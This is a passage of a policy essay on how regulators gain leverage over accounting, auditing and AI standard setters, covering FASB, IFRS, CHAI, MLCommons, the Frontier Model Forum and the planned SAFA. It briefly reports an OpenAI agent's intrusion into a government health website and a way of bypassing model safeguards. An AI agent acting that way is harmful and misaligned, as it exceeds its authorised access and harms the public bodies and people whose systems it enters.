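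In its 2003 policy statement, the SEC asked for "timely notice" without defining "timely." In December 2006 the FAF gave 19 days' notice, over the holidays, that it would reappoint Herz and appoint or reappoint six trustees. The SEC does not seem to have objected to any of these choices, but it wanted a firmer procedure and drew up a nine-page brief. John Radford, a trustee, said the level of detail had put the board off.

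The two sides cut the brief to a two-page memo, which the FAF's chairman sent to the SEC on 9 March 2007. CFO reported that the FAF would generally give 45 days' notice of an appointment, and never less than 30. The SEC could suggest its own candidates, learn who the finalists were and interview them, but the FAF would still make the final decision.

This gave the SEC most of what a regulator needs to object in time, and it took about three months. But a court probably wouldn't enforce it, and either side could let it lapse without an announcement. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it has worked, because the two sides hold these discussions in private. The FAF has kept its formal power to choose and was still using it in November 2026, but the 2001 episode suggests that it will rarely appoint someone the SEC firmly opposes, whatever the document provides.

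#### Statutory recognition and funding

In March 2002, the POB told the Senate that an oversight body needed funding "beyond the reach of the profession". It proposed fees on public companies and wanted the heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to appoint the new body's first chair. In July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which used such fees to fund both the FASB and a new audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Act had the SEC appoint the PCAOB's members after consulting the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury. The POB had a workable plan ready when Congress wanted one, though the Enron scandal did far more to get the law passed.

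The fee removed the funders' easiest threat, to withhold money, because the law requires each public company to pay a share based on its market value. CFO Dive reports that 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million in 2024, an average of about $4,900 each. The FASB can also sell publications, as long as the SEC is satisfied that the income does not threaten the FASB's independence. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) records the FAF's assurance that it and its two boards do not accept contributions from the accounting profession.

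The fee may also have helped the FASB resist political pressure. In 2003 members of the House proposed a bill that would have delayed a new stock-option standard for a three-year study. The bill failed, and the FASB eventually made companies record options as an expense, which it had failed to do in 1994. But the Enron scandal had also made flattering accounts harder to defend, and the same funding did not stop the board from yielding to pressure in 2009.

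The SEC's recognition of the FASB is less secure than the fee. The SEC (2003) reserved the right to revise its policy statement if the FASB or the FAF stopped meeting the conditions, or whenever it thought this necessary. It treated the statement as exempt from notice and comment, so a later Commission could probably revise it without seeking public comment. By contrast, only Congress can repeal the fee or the statutory conditions. The SEC expects the FASB to take up urgent issues that SEC staff refer to it, within a time the SEC finds acceptable, though it promised not to dictate the outcome. The arrangement has lasted 23 years, and the SEC still relied on the 2003 statement when it reviewed the fee for 2025.

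Compulsory funding gives the government some power over a standard setter's budget. The White House budget office has decided that automatic federal spending cuts apply to the FASB's fee, although companies pay it, not taxpayers. The fee fell to $32.8 million in 2025 and by a further 11% in 2026, when it covered a little over half of a $55.3 million budget. The FAF said the budget was enough, and Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, saw the reduction as ordinary cost-cutting.

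He was more worried about the PCAOB, where the SEC's budget power is stronger. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget 9.4% smaller than the previous year's and a fee 18.4% lower. The chair's pay fell by 52% and the other members' by 42%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the fee a tax on companies and described the budget as an important part of his agency's oversight. Castonguay thought the SEC wanted the PCAOB to "do less with less". A regulator designing a levy should therefore ask the legislature for a formula or a minimum budget, since a later agency head may want the body to be weak.

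#### The IFRS Foundation's Monitoring Board

A monitoring board spreads influence among several authorities. The IFRS Foundation created one in 2009 to answer complaints that a private body was writing accounting rules for much of the world without supervision. The Monitoring Board helps choose the foundation's trustees and must approve their appointment, and the trustees choose the IASB's members. The board's nine members are the SEC, the European Commission, authorities from Brazil, Britain, China, Japan and South Korea, and two groups from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board, 2026), so no single government can install its own candidates.

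But a member can still act alone, as the SEC did in September 2025 when its chair, Atkins, tied its acceptance of IASB standards to the board's funding. Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* explains that the SEC had considered stable funding important when it dropped the reconciliation requirement in 2007. The foundation added a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), in 2021, so its trustees had to find money for both.

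Atkins also urged the foundation to put accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues", Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* (2025) reported. The SEC's chief accountant argued more narrowly in December that the funding imbalance could damage the quality of accounting standards. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *Highlights From The 2025 AICPA Conference*, he said that foreign companies filing with the SEC had a market value of about $14 trillion and that 75% of them used the IASB's standards. The SEC's threat matters because so many large companies use those standards, but carrying it out would cause major disruption for the same reason.

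In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) approved a five-year plan based on separate reviews of what each board would need. The ISSB has commitments from philanthropic, governmental and other contributors for 2027 to 2031, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*. Separate plans partly address the SEC's complaint. Its warning probably contributed to them, but the foundation was already short of money and reorganising, so it had its own reasons to work out what each board cost.

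The Monitoring Board has lasted 17 years without settling who funds the foundation. In March 2026 its members were still stressing the need for stable, broad-based funding and discussing changes to the oversight model. The foundation has chosen former regulators for its top posts. AB Magazine reported that Sam Woods, who had run the Bank of England's supervisory arm, would chair the IASB from October 2026. Steven Maijoor, a former head of the EU's securities regulator, will chair the trustees from January 2027. Neither comes from an audit firm or a company that prepares accounts, but both have spent years at the kinds of authorities that sit on the Monitoring Board.

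#### Two layers of oversight for auditing standards

International auditing standards have a more elaborate system. One board writes auditing standards and another writes ethics rules for accountants. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), set up in 2005, approves both boards' members and checks that the boards follow proper procedures. The PIOB's own members are appointed by the Monitoring Group, which consists of the European Commission, the World Bank and five international bodies of financial regulators or supervisors. An SEC official has chaired the group since March 2026.

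For years the two boards belonged to the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the profession's global association. In July 2020 the Monitoring Group published reforms intended to make them more independent. The boards now sit in a separate non-profit foundation, the International Foundation for Ethics and Audit. A nominations committee recommends members, and the PIOB approves them. According to the PIOB (2025), the ethics board reached the reforms' target of 16 members with its appointments for 2026. The auditing board also launched a joint advisory group with the ethics board for people who use audited accounts (IAASB, 2026).

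These reforms changed the boards' membership faster than their funding. IFAC's *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (January 2026) still listed money from outside the accountancy profession as something to secure. IFAC's leadership was also working with the Monitoring Group to merge the PIOB into a reshaped foundation, and it wanted the standards to reflect practitioners' views.

A merger could save money and end some duplication, but it would also put the overseer inside the organisation it oversees. The profession is helping to redesign its own supervision, much as US audit firms did in 2001 and 2002, but this time several public authorities are negotiating with it and control the PIOB's appointments. In March 2026 the Monitoring Group (2026) extended the terms of the PIOB's chair and three other members to the end of 2027. The three members were already in their second terms, which suggests that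 the authorities wanted to keep experienced people until they had settled the new structure.

### Choosing what to ask for first

A regulator without the legislature's help can still get by-laws and a protocol within months. It should make compliance with both a published condition of recognition, so that a body that quietly drops a public seat risks losing the recognition it needs. It can then invite other authorities to join a monitoring board, which will take longer and require each authority to give up some freedom.

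A compulsory fee usually becomes possible only after a scandal. The FASB, for example, relied partly on contributions until after Enron's collapse. A regulator that wants a fee should draft the legal text beforehand and estimate what each firm would pay, because legislation can follow a scandal quickly. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley less than eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

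## Finding who has leverage over AI standards and safety-framework bodies

No private AI body in the United States has standing comparable to what the SEC gave the FASB. Several organisations write tests and guidance for AI developers, but companies mostly follow them by choice, so a regulator has little recognition to withdraw. It can still offer recognition or, if it has some power over the companies that fund these bodies, press those companies.

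### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices for the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members' fees pay for the Forum, which says its board is made up of their representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names six board members, one from each company. Four of them have jobs in policy or external affairs. Three of the six companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are reportedly planning a new standards authority of their own.

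A consumer group couldn't join the Forum, because members must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Outsiders can contribute in two ways, though neither gives them a vote. Outside biosafety experts attend the Forum's working group on biology. The Forum is also taking comments until 21 December on a draft scale for rating techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

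Much of the Forum's output is legally non-binding advice on safety frameworks, the written policies in which developers say which model capabilities or risks require which safeguards. A May 2025 brief, for example, discusses when a model's abilities in biology should lead to more testing or stronger protection. The members also agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

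The Forum had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, about a twentieth of the FASB's budget for 2026. Its members could easily pay for a replacement, so they would probably not give up much to save it. A regulator that wanted public members on the Forum's board would need some power over the six companies.

MLCommons is a larger engineering consortium that writes benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Its early benchmarks measured computing performance, and it now has a safety benchmark called AILuminate. MLCommons says Google, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm paid for its first AI safety work. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme to assess the reliability of companies' AI systems, with KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm among the backers.

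The consortium's voting rules favour companies over non-profits and government agencies. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists dues of $90,000 a year, plus a joining fee of the same amount, for any of these organisations with at least 500 employees, but only companies get a vote. Smaller organisations pay $18,000, and again only the companies can vote. Academics join free and can vote. The list includes a warning that fees would rise in June 2025, so the current amounts may be higher.

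Anyone can join the working group behind AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test, so a consumer group can help develop the test without having a say in running the consortium. In December 2025, MLCommons' *Leadership* page listed ten board members. Eight came from companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and Intel. The other two were a Harvard professor and a member of MLCommons' staff.

Votes for non-profit members would be an easy first request, since the companies would give up very little by granting them. But MLCommons has more than 125 members, so a few extra votes might never change a decision, and one or two board seats would be worth more.

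A regulator might have some influence because MLCommons wants its work to shape international standards. MLCommons says its safety group's methods inform the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national standards bodies vote. Those bodies could ask who had a vote in the consortium before accepting its methods.

### Federal officials and the Coalition for Health AI

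The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) writes guidance on the use of AI in American healthcare. Its dealings with the federal government show how quickly a body can lose official support that has no legal basis. CHAI's policy director, Orr-Ewing (2025), described it as "an industry-led, public-private partnership". A 2024 CHAI presentation listed ten federal bodies as partners, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

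Brian Anderson, a doctor, helped found CHAI in 2021 and became its first chief executive when it relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024. CHAI (2024) announced a board with seven voting members. Four came from the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Johns Hopkins and Stanford. The others were Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a venture capital investor and the head of a non-profit society for digital medicine.

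Two federal officials joined them as non-voting liaisons. Troy Tazbaz ran the FDA's digital health centre, and Micky Tripathi coordinated health information technology for HHS.

Patients had a weaker position. CHAI gave them an advisory board, but its two co-chairs were a Google health executive and the head of the digital medicine society. The National Health Council, a patient advocacy group that partnered with CHAI, promised to encourage its members to join the working groups. This probably brought more patients' views to the drafting than to CHAI's governing board.

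CHAI's money came mainly from organisations with a stake in its results. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the founding health systems pledged $1.25 million. Some startups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, according to one of them. If CHAI judged such a startup's products, it would have a financial interest in their sales.

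#### The assurance labs

CHAI's main proposal was a national network of roughly 30 "assurance labs" that would test AI tools before hospitals bought them. The FDA had reasons to like the idea, and its commissioner, Robert Califf, spoke at CHAI's launch and said AI oversight was too large a job for the agency alone. Official backing could have made the labs' approval very valuable to companies selling to hospitals, even if no law required it.

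Republicans in Congress objected to the FDA's role. In a letter of 18 June 2024, they warned the agency against outsourcing its work to organisations that "do not ensure the small business community has a place in their governance". At a House hearing, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said that CHAI was not a diverse body and noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members, according to Healthcare IT News' *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps*.

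Large technology companies had only one of the seven votes on CHAI's board, and Michael Pencina, the board's Duke member, told Fierce Healthcare that this made the lawmakers' statement false. The investor on the board also led CHAI's advisory board for startups, and the Johns Hopkins member ran a health AI company. But small firms had to rely on those two people to represent them, and the lawmakers wanted CHAI to guarantee small firms a place.

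Both officials left the board in July, within weeks of the letter. Tripathi said his new job as HHS's chief AI officer could create conflicts of interest. The FDA said it no longer needed to engage with CHAI "at that level". Neither mentioned Congress, though the timing makes the letter a plausible reason. If so, pressure for wider representation led the board's only public officials to leave.

HHS kept promoting the labs without them. In September 2024 its deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the administration would launch a national network, and Anderson said he didn't know what she meant. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that four House Republicans asked Tripathi to "walk back support" for CHAI's model because they expected it to lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulation. In January 2025, days before President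 Trump took office, HHS published a plan that cited CHAI's proposal and said that new rules might encourage joint testing by public and private bodies.

The plan for labs, CHAI's largest project, collapsed soon afterwards, but CHAI did not announce a change of direction until June. The project was already failing before the new administration attacked it. Anderson later called the labs a misstep and said hospitals turned out to be more interested in monitoring the tools they already used than in testing tools before buying them. CHAI had also not settled basic questions, such as who would pay for the tests and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest.

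#### The attack in October 2025

HHS publicly broke with CHAI that autumn. Deputy secretary Jim O'Neill told Politico, "They don't speak for us," as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. He said CHAI could become a cartel that startups would have to join to compete.

In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, O'Neill and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, accused the Biden administration of handing a regulator's duties to large technology companies and hospital systems that might want to undercut new competitors. They also said that CHAI had federal appointees on its board while HHS was planning outside audits for which CHAI was a leading candidate. On 8 October the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised their article and warned against letting CHAI build a "regulatory cartel", according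 to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

The complaint about conflicts of interest was reasonable, because an organisation that might win official work should not have the officials' colleagues in its boardroom while they plan that work. The claim that the Biden administration had given CHAI "the power to regulate" was wrong, and O'Neill himself told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority. CHAI did appear to have official approval, which might still have influenced hospitals.

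Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attack, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer gave up his board seat. Anderson said no healthcare providers left and several joined, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health system. The technology companies have large interests in Washington beyond healthcare, which may explain the difference. An executive who had worked with CHAI thought the affair left lasting doubts about whether joining an industry consortium was worth the risk.

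O'Neill and Makary wanted CHAI to stop "regulating" and concentrate on advice and education. They did not ask it to change its board. They said HHS would not let any private group act as a regulator with implied government backing, so CHAI could not earn that backing by changing how it was governed. In 1996, by contrast, Levitt had told the FAF's trustees which changes would satisfy him.

The dispute over CHAI is the best-documented case of officials challenging who governs one of these three bodies, and even here they did not press for public members. The lawmakers were mainly concerned about small companies. CHAI has separately given a board seat to Dr Rhee, who represents community health centres, which serve over 30 million people. The chairman welcomed Dr Rhee and told CHAI that this perspective was particularly valuable. The seat brings the board somewhat closer to poorer patients,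 although Dr Rhee still speaks for organisations that provide care.

CHAI has since found a private route to influence. In May, CHAI (2026) published playbooks on managing AI, which hospitals can use to prepare for a voluntary certification from the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals. HHS still has some indirect leverage over this route. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts the Joint Commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions, and HHS decides which accreditors Medicare accepts. The FDA also has statutory power over AI tools that count as medical devices and can recognise private standards for them. Either agency could make wider representation a condition of its approval, but its current leaders would first have to want private standards.

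### European standards and the Commission's fallback power

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, are writing the standards that the European Commission requested for the AI Act. Companies that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, which is why Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, expect many to follow them. CEN and CENELEC will adopt some international standards directly, but in other areas the international standards were not good enough for the Act.

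Under Article 41 of the Act, the European Commission can adopt "common specifications" of its own if the two organisations decline a request, miss the deadline or produce standards that fall short. It can therefore threaten to act without needing a new law. It has good reason to prefer the organisations' work, though, because it would otherwise need to find the experts and win the approval of national governments.

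EU law also allows the Commission to help fund groups that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in European standard setting. A US agency that wanted the same representation at MLCommons would have to persuade the consortium to admit the groups and then find somebody to pay for their time.

#### What 50 standards experts said

Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, interviewed 50 experts about international AI standards, using bias in large language models as their example. The experts said that money matters a great deal. Because people who write standards have an interest in keeping that work, the researchers also interviewed people who use standards and people from competing bodies.

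Interviewees thought that the traditional bodies had good reputations and solid procedures. ISO's joint AI committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. But interviewees also said that small firms, civil society groups and people from poorer countries were underrepresented. One compared large technology companies' well-paid experts, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts, who struggle to manage five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures.

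ISO and IEC give each country one vote, but this doesn't remove the imbalance, because a multinational company can put its experts on several national committees. Some of the newest AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Interviewees thought these companies had little reason to learn the standards system because their models, unlike computers on the internet, work well without shared standards.

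Wider participation also has a drawback. Some interviewees said that new members who could not attend regularly reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. A regulator that asks for public seats should therefore also ask for money and training for the people who fill them, because unpaid volunteers who often miss meetings may slow a committee down without changing what it writes.

Roberts and Ziosi also looked at whether these bodies can keep up with AI. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and its drafters have to reach a consensus that may not exist. One interviewee pointed out that a standard based on a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. The rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as a warning sign. Engineers who can measure that ratio still cannot settle whether it is the right test of fairness.

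The study recommends that traditional bodies write broad standards for problems that experts already understand, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Industry consortia and government AI institutes would develop the detailed, fast-changing tests. MLCommons already has a formal link with the ISO/IEC committee, but the government institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak.

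That is a sensible way to address the problem of speed, but it makes the problem of representation worse. A broad standard may say only that a developer must test for serious risks. The people who write the test then decide what counts as passing, and they would often work for consortia in which companies have nearly all the votes. The case for public members is therefore stronger at the consortia than at ISO.

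The study is a limited guide to frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi say that one case study cannot represent every issue, and bias depends unusually heavily on local law and values. Experts from different countries might agree more easily on a test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but they might also find it harder to discuss because governments and companies would want to keep much of the evidence secret.

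Poorer countries can do better in a body where governments hold the seats. In June, 29 of the 42 national delegations at a meeting of the UN telecommunications agency's security standards group came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Delegations must attend to have any influence, though attendance doesn't prove they have it.

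### Which authorities can act and which can only ask

The table lists the authorities with the most obvious influence over AI standards or the companies that fund them. The last column shows whether each has a fallback power to set requirements itself.

| Authority | What it can grant or withhold | Position in late 2026 | Fallback power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies testing frontier models | A government assessment and help in choosing early users | Voluntary, under an executive order | None under the order |
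| US Congress | Any legal duty or official recognition | Bills and drafts only | Yes, by passing a law |
| US competition authorities | Reassurance about joint work, or an investigation | Existing statutes | No, they can only challenge unlawful conduct |
| US government buyers | Contracts | Existing purchasing powers | Only for what they buy |
| US health department and FDA | Approval of devices and recognition of standards for them | Existing statutes | Yes, for medical devices |
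| California | Enforcement of developers' disclosure duties | In force | Yes, by passing another law |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Legal status for standards, and fines | In force | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert testing | No power to demand access | No |
| Australian government | Permission to operate, subject to safety duties | Announced, without a draft bill | Not until Parliament acts |

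#### Federal testing and Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on the framework expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

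An agency could offer developers a quick and competent review in return for better governance at the Frontier Model Forum, but it could not use the order to penalize them for refusing. TechTarget (2026) questions whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts. That is a fair doubt, but the pressure would come from the government's power as a customer, not from the order.

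The order's history also suggests that the companies have some power over the threat of government action. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) states that the president postponed a broader version on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. If companies can get an order narrowed, they have less reason to make concessions to the agencies that would carry it out.

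The federal government can still act forcefully. In June it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after concern about a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Developers will remember that, but they can infer little from it about whether an agency would act over a board's membership. Threatening to use such powers to win board seats would also raise the legal problem of using a power for an unrelated purpose.

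The government also runs its own testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which could give it an alternative to private tests. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed NIST to examine major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier company or require public reporting of the results. The first benchmark from the centre's partnership with the company Scale AI appeared in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions, which Scale has used to evaluate about 30 models. A regulator with good tests of its own can ask more of MLCommons because it does not need the consortium's tests.

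Congress could go much further. Some bills would require developers to have certain models evaluated before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Legislators would have to specify who may carry out the evaluations, and could require those evaluators to be independent of the companies. In June, Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. If Congress suspended state duties before federal ones took effect, developers would have less to fear from a refusal in the meantime.

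#### Competition and purchasing

US competition authorities can reassure companies as well as threaten to investigate them. The Justice Department issues business review letters saying whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Developers planning to share safety information or agree on common tests might value such a letter, and the department can reasonably ask how the body stops its largest members from using the rules against smaller ones.

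Public members would be part of a good answer to that question, though a fair voting rule might be enough. O'Neill called CHAI a cartel, but proving it would be much harder. His department, HHS, does not enforce the general antitrust laws, so his warning could damage CHAI's reputation but could not lead directly to an HHS case.

Federal buyers could act faster. An agency could require suppliers to pass a particular benchmark, and it could accept only tests from bodies with a balance of interests on their boards. This would put pressure on MLCommons, whose members want to sell products. It would work less well if only one good test existed, since the agency would have to accept it or go without.

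#### California

California's main frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

The law gives private standard setters a modest role. A developer must describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could cite the Forum's papers as examples of those practices. But the state does not certify the Forum as their source, and the law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. State officials can enforce the disclosure requirement, but they can't make the Forum change its board.

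California's legislature could require any body cited in a framework to meet a test of independence. The state has already legislated, so this threat would be believable if there were no chance of Congress overriding the state. States can also expect federal opposition in court, since the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

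#### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce serious risks. The Act scheduled the Commission's power to fine these developers to begin in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also involved the public without asking a private body for seats. Until formal standards are ready, developers can use an official code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code in 2025, after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. The companies strongly influenced the discussion because they knew the most about their models, but they did not choose the drafters.

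Of all the authorities in the table, the Commission is in the strongest position to bargain over governance, because it can set rules, punish developers and decide which standards receive legal status. It has less direct influence over the Forum's American board, because a company can follow EU rules in Europe and leave its trade body unchanged. The Commission could increase that influence by refusing to rely on the Forum's guidance when it writes the next code.

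#### Britain and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute has to rely on persuasion. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, and only new legislation could give it one, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Its tests have found dozens of weaknesses before release, which helps developers, and other countries' institutes use its software. Those are good reasons for a company to cooperate, as long as nobody with more power objects.

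In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and Britain did not regain access for 17 days. The arrangement had depended on goodwill from the start, and the White House interrupted it with a request. The institute could still ask a standard setter for observer status, since its staff would have a lot to contribute. If the standard setter refused, the institute would have little leverage beyond threatening to stop helping.

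On 10 November, Australia's government announced plans to impose legal duties on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to secure their systems, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards as the technology changes. A new regulator, with technical help from Australia's AI Safety Institute, would enforce the duties with "significant penalties".

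The same day, the government published recommendations from its review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. The incident gives ministers a reason to act that voters can easily understand. But ministers have not published a bill or decided which companies it would cover, how large the penalties would be or what independent evaluation would involve. Developers might also choose to do without the Australian market if complying with the duties became too expensive.

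The consultation on the bill is a good time to ask who will write the updated standards. Ministers could require independent directors and published votes at any private body whose standards the regulator adopts. If they wait until after the law passes, the only detailed standards ready for the regulator to use may be those of the companies' own forum.

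## Applying the steps to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would write safety standards for the most capable AI models. They have not settled its membership or powers. A regulator could therefore ask for public members before any company holds a seat it would have to give up, an advantage the SEC did not have in 1996.

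### From a federal watchdog to a private plan

The idea came from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He wanted the US to set up a body like FINRA, under federal oversight and funded mostly by the industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models counted as "frontier". If the dangers grew, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

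Hassabis wrote that the board should include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describing a board with an independent majority of Turing Award winners and other experts, alongside people from industry, government and open-source development. Levitt had to fight for a board like this in 1996, whereas here an industry leader proposed it. But Hassabis seems to have meant independent experts, and he did not mention seats for consumers, workers or anyone else chosen to represent the public.

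The other leading developers liked the plan but disagreed about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what the SEC would do. In September, Gadinis described the Treasury's planned body as reporting to a Treasury official, so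 either the design had changed or one of the accounts is wrong.

The administration also drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. The order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes it to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be right, since opposition from two powerful executives could easily have led officials to withdraw their support.

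The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government got involved. On 14 September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day OpenAI said that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

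On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays that report, SAFA would support outside groups that test models before release and set guidelines for reporting safety incidents. It would also define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice and decide who qualifies as an independent auditor. The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should run its own tests. Some members thought the federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

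For chief executive, the planners were also considering Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. 李 adds that the planners had not yet approached some of the candidates. None of these reports gives the make-up of the rest of the board, so it isn't clear whether the plan kept the independent majority after losing federal oversight. Hassabis, who had proposed that majority, stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

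### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

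IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes much of the accord's text. Each company promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards, and they accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

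Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Accord could help SAFA, because six companies now need outside auditors and SAFA plans to decide who is qualified to be one. But it could also make SAFA unnecessary if the signatories write their own standards at their regular meetings, which will include Meta and Nvidia.

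The following Sunday, Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that it will also deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force has 120 days to report on subjects including standards for advanced models. Its report should therefore arrive around February 2027. UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks* reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or regulations at its first meeting.

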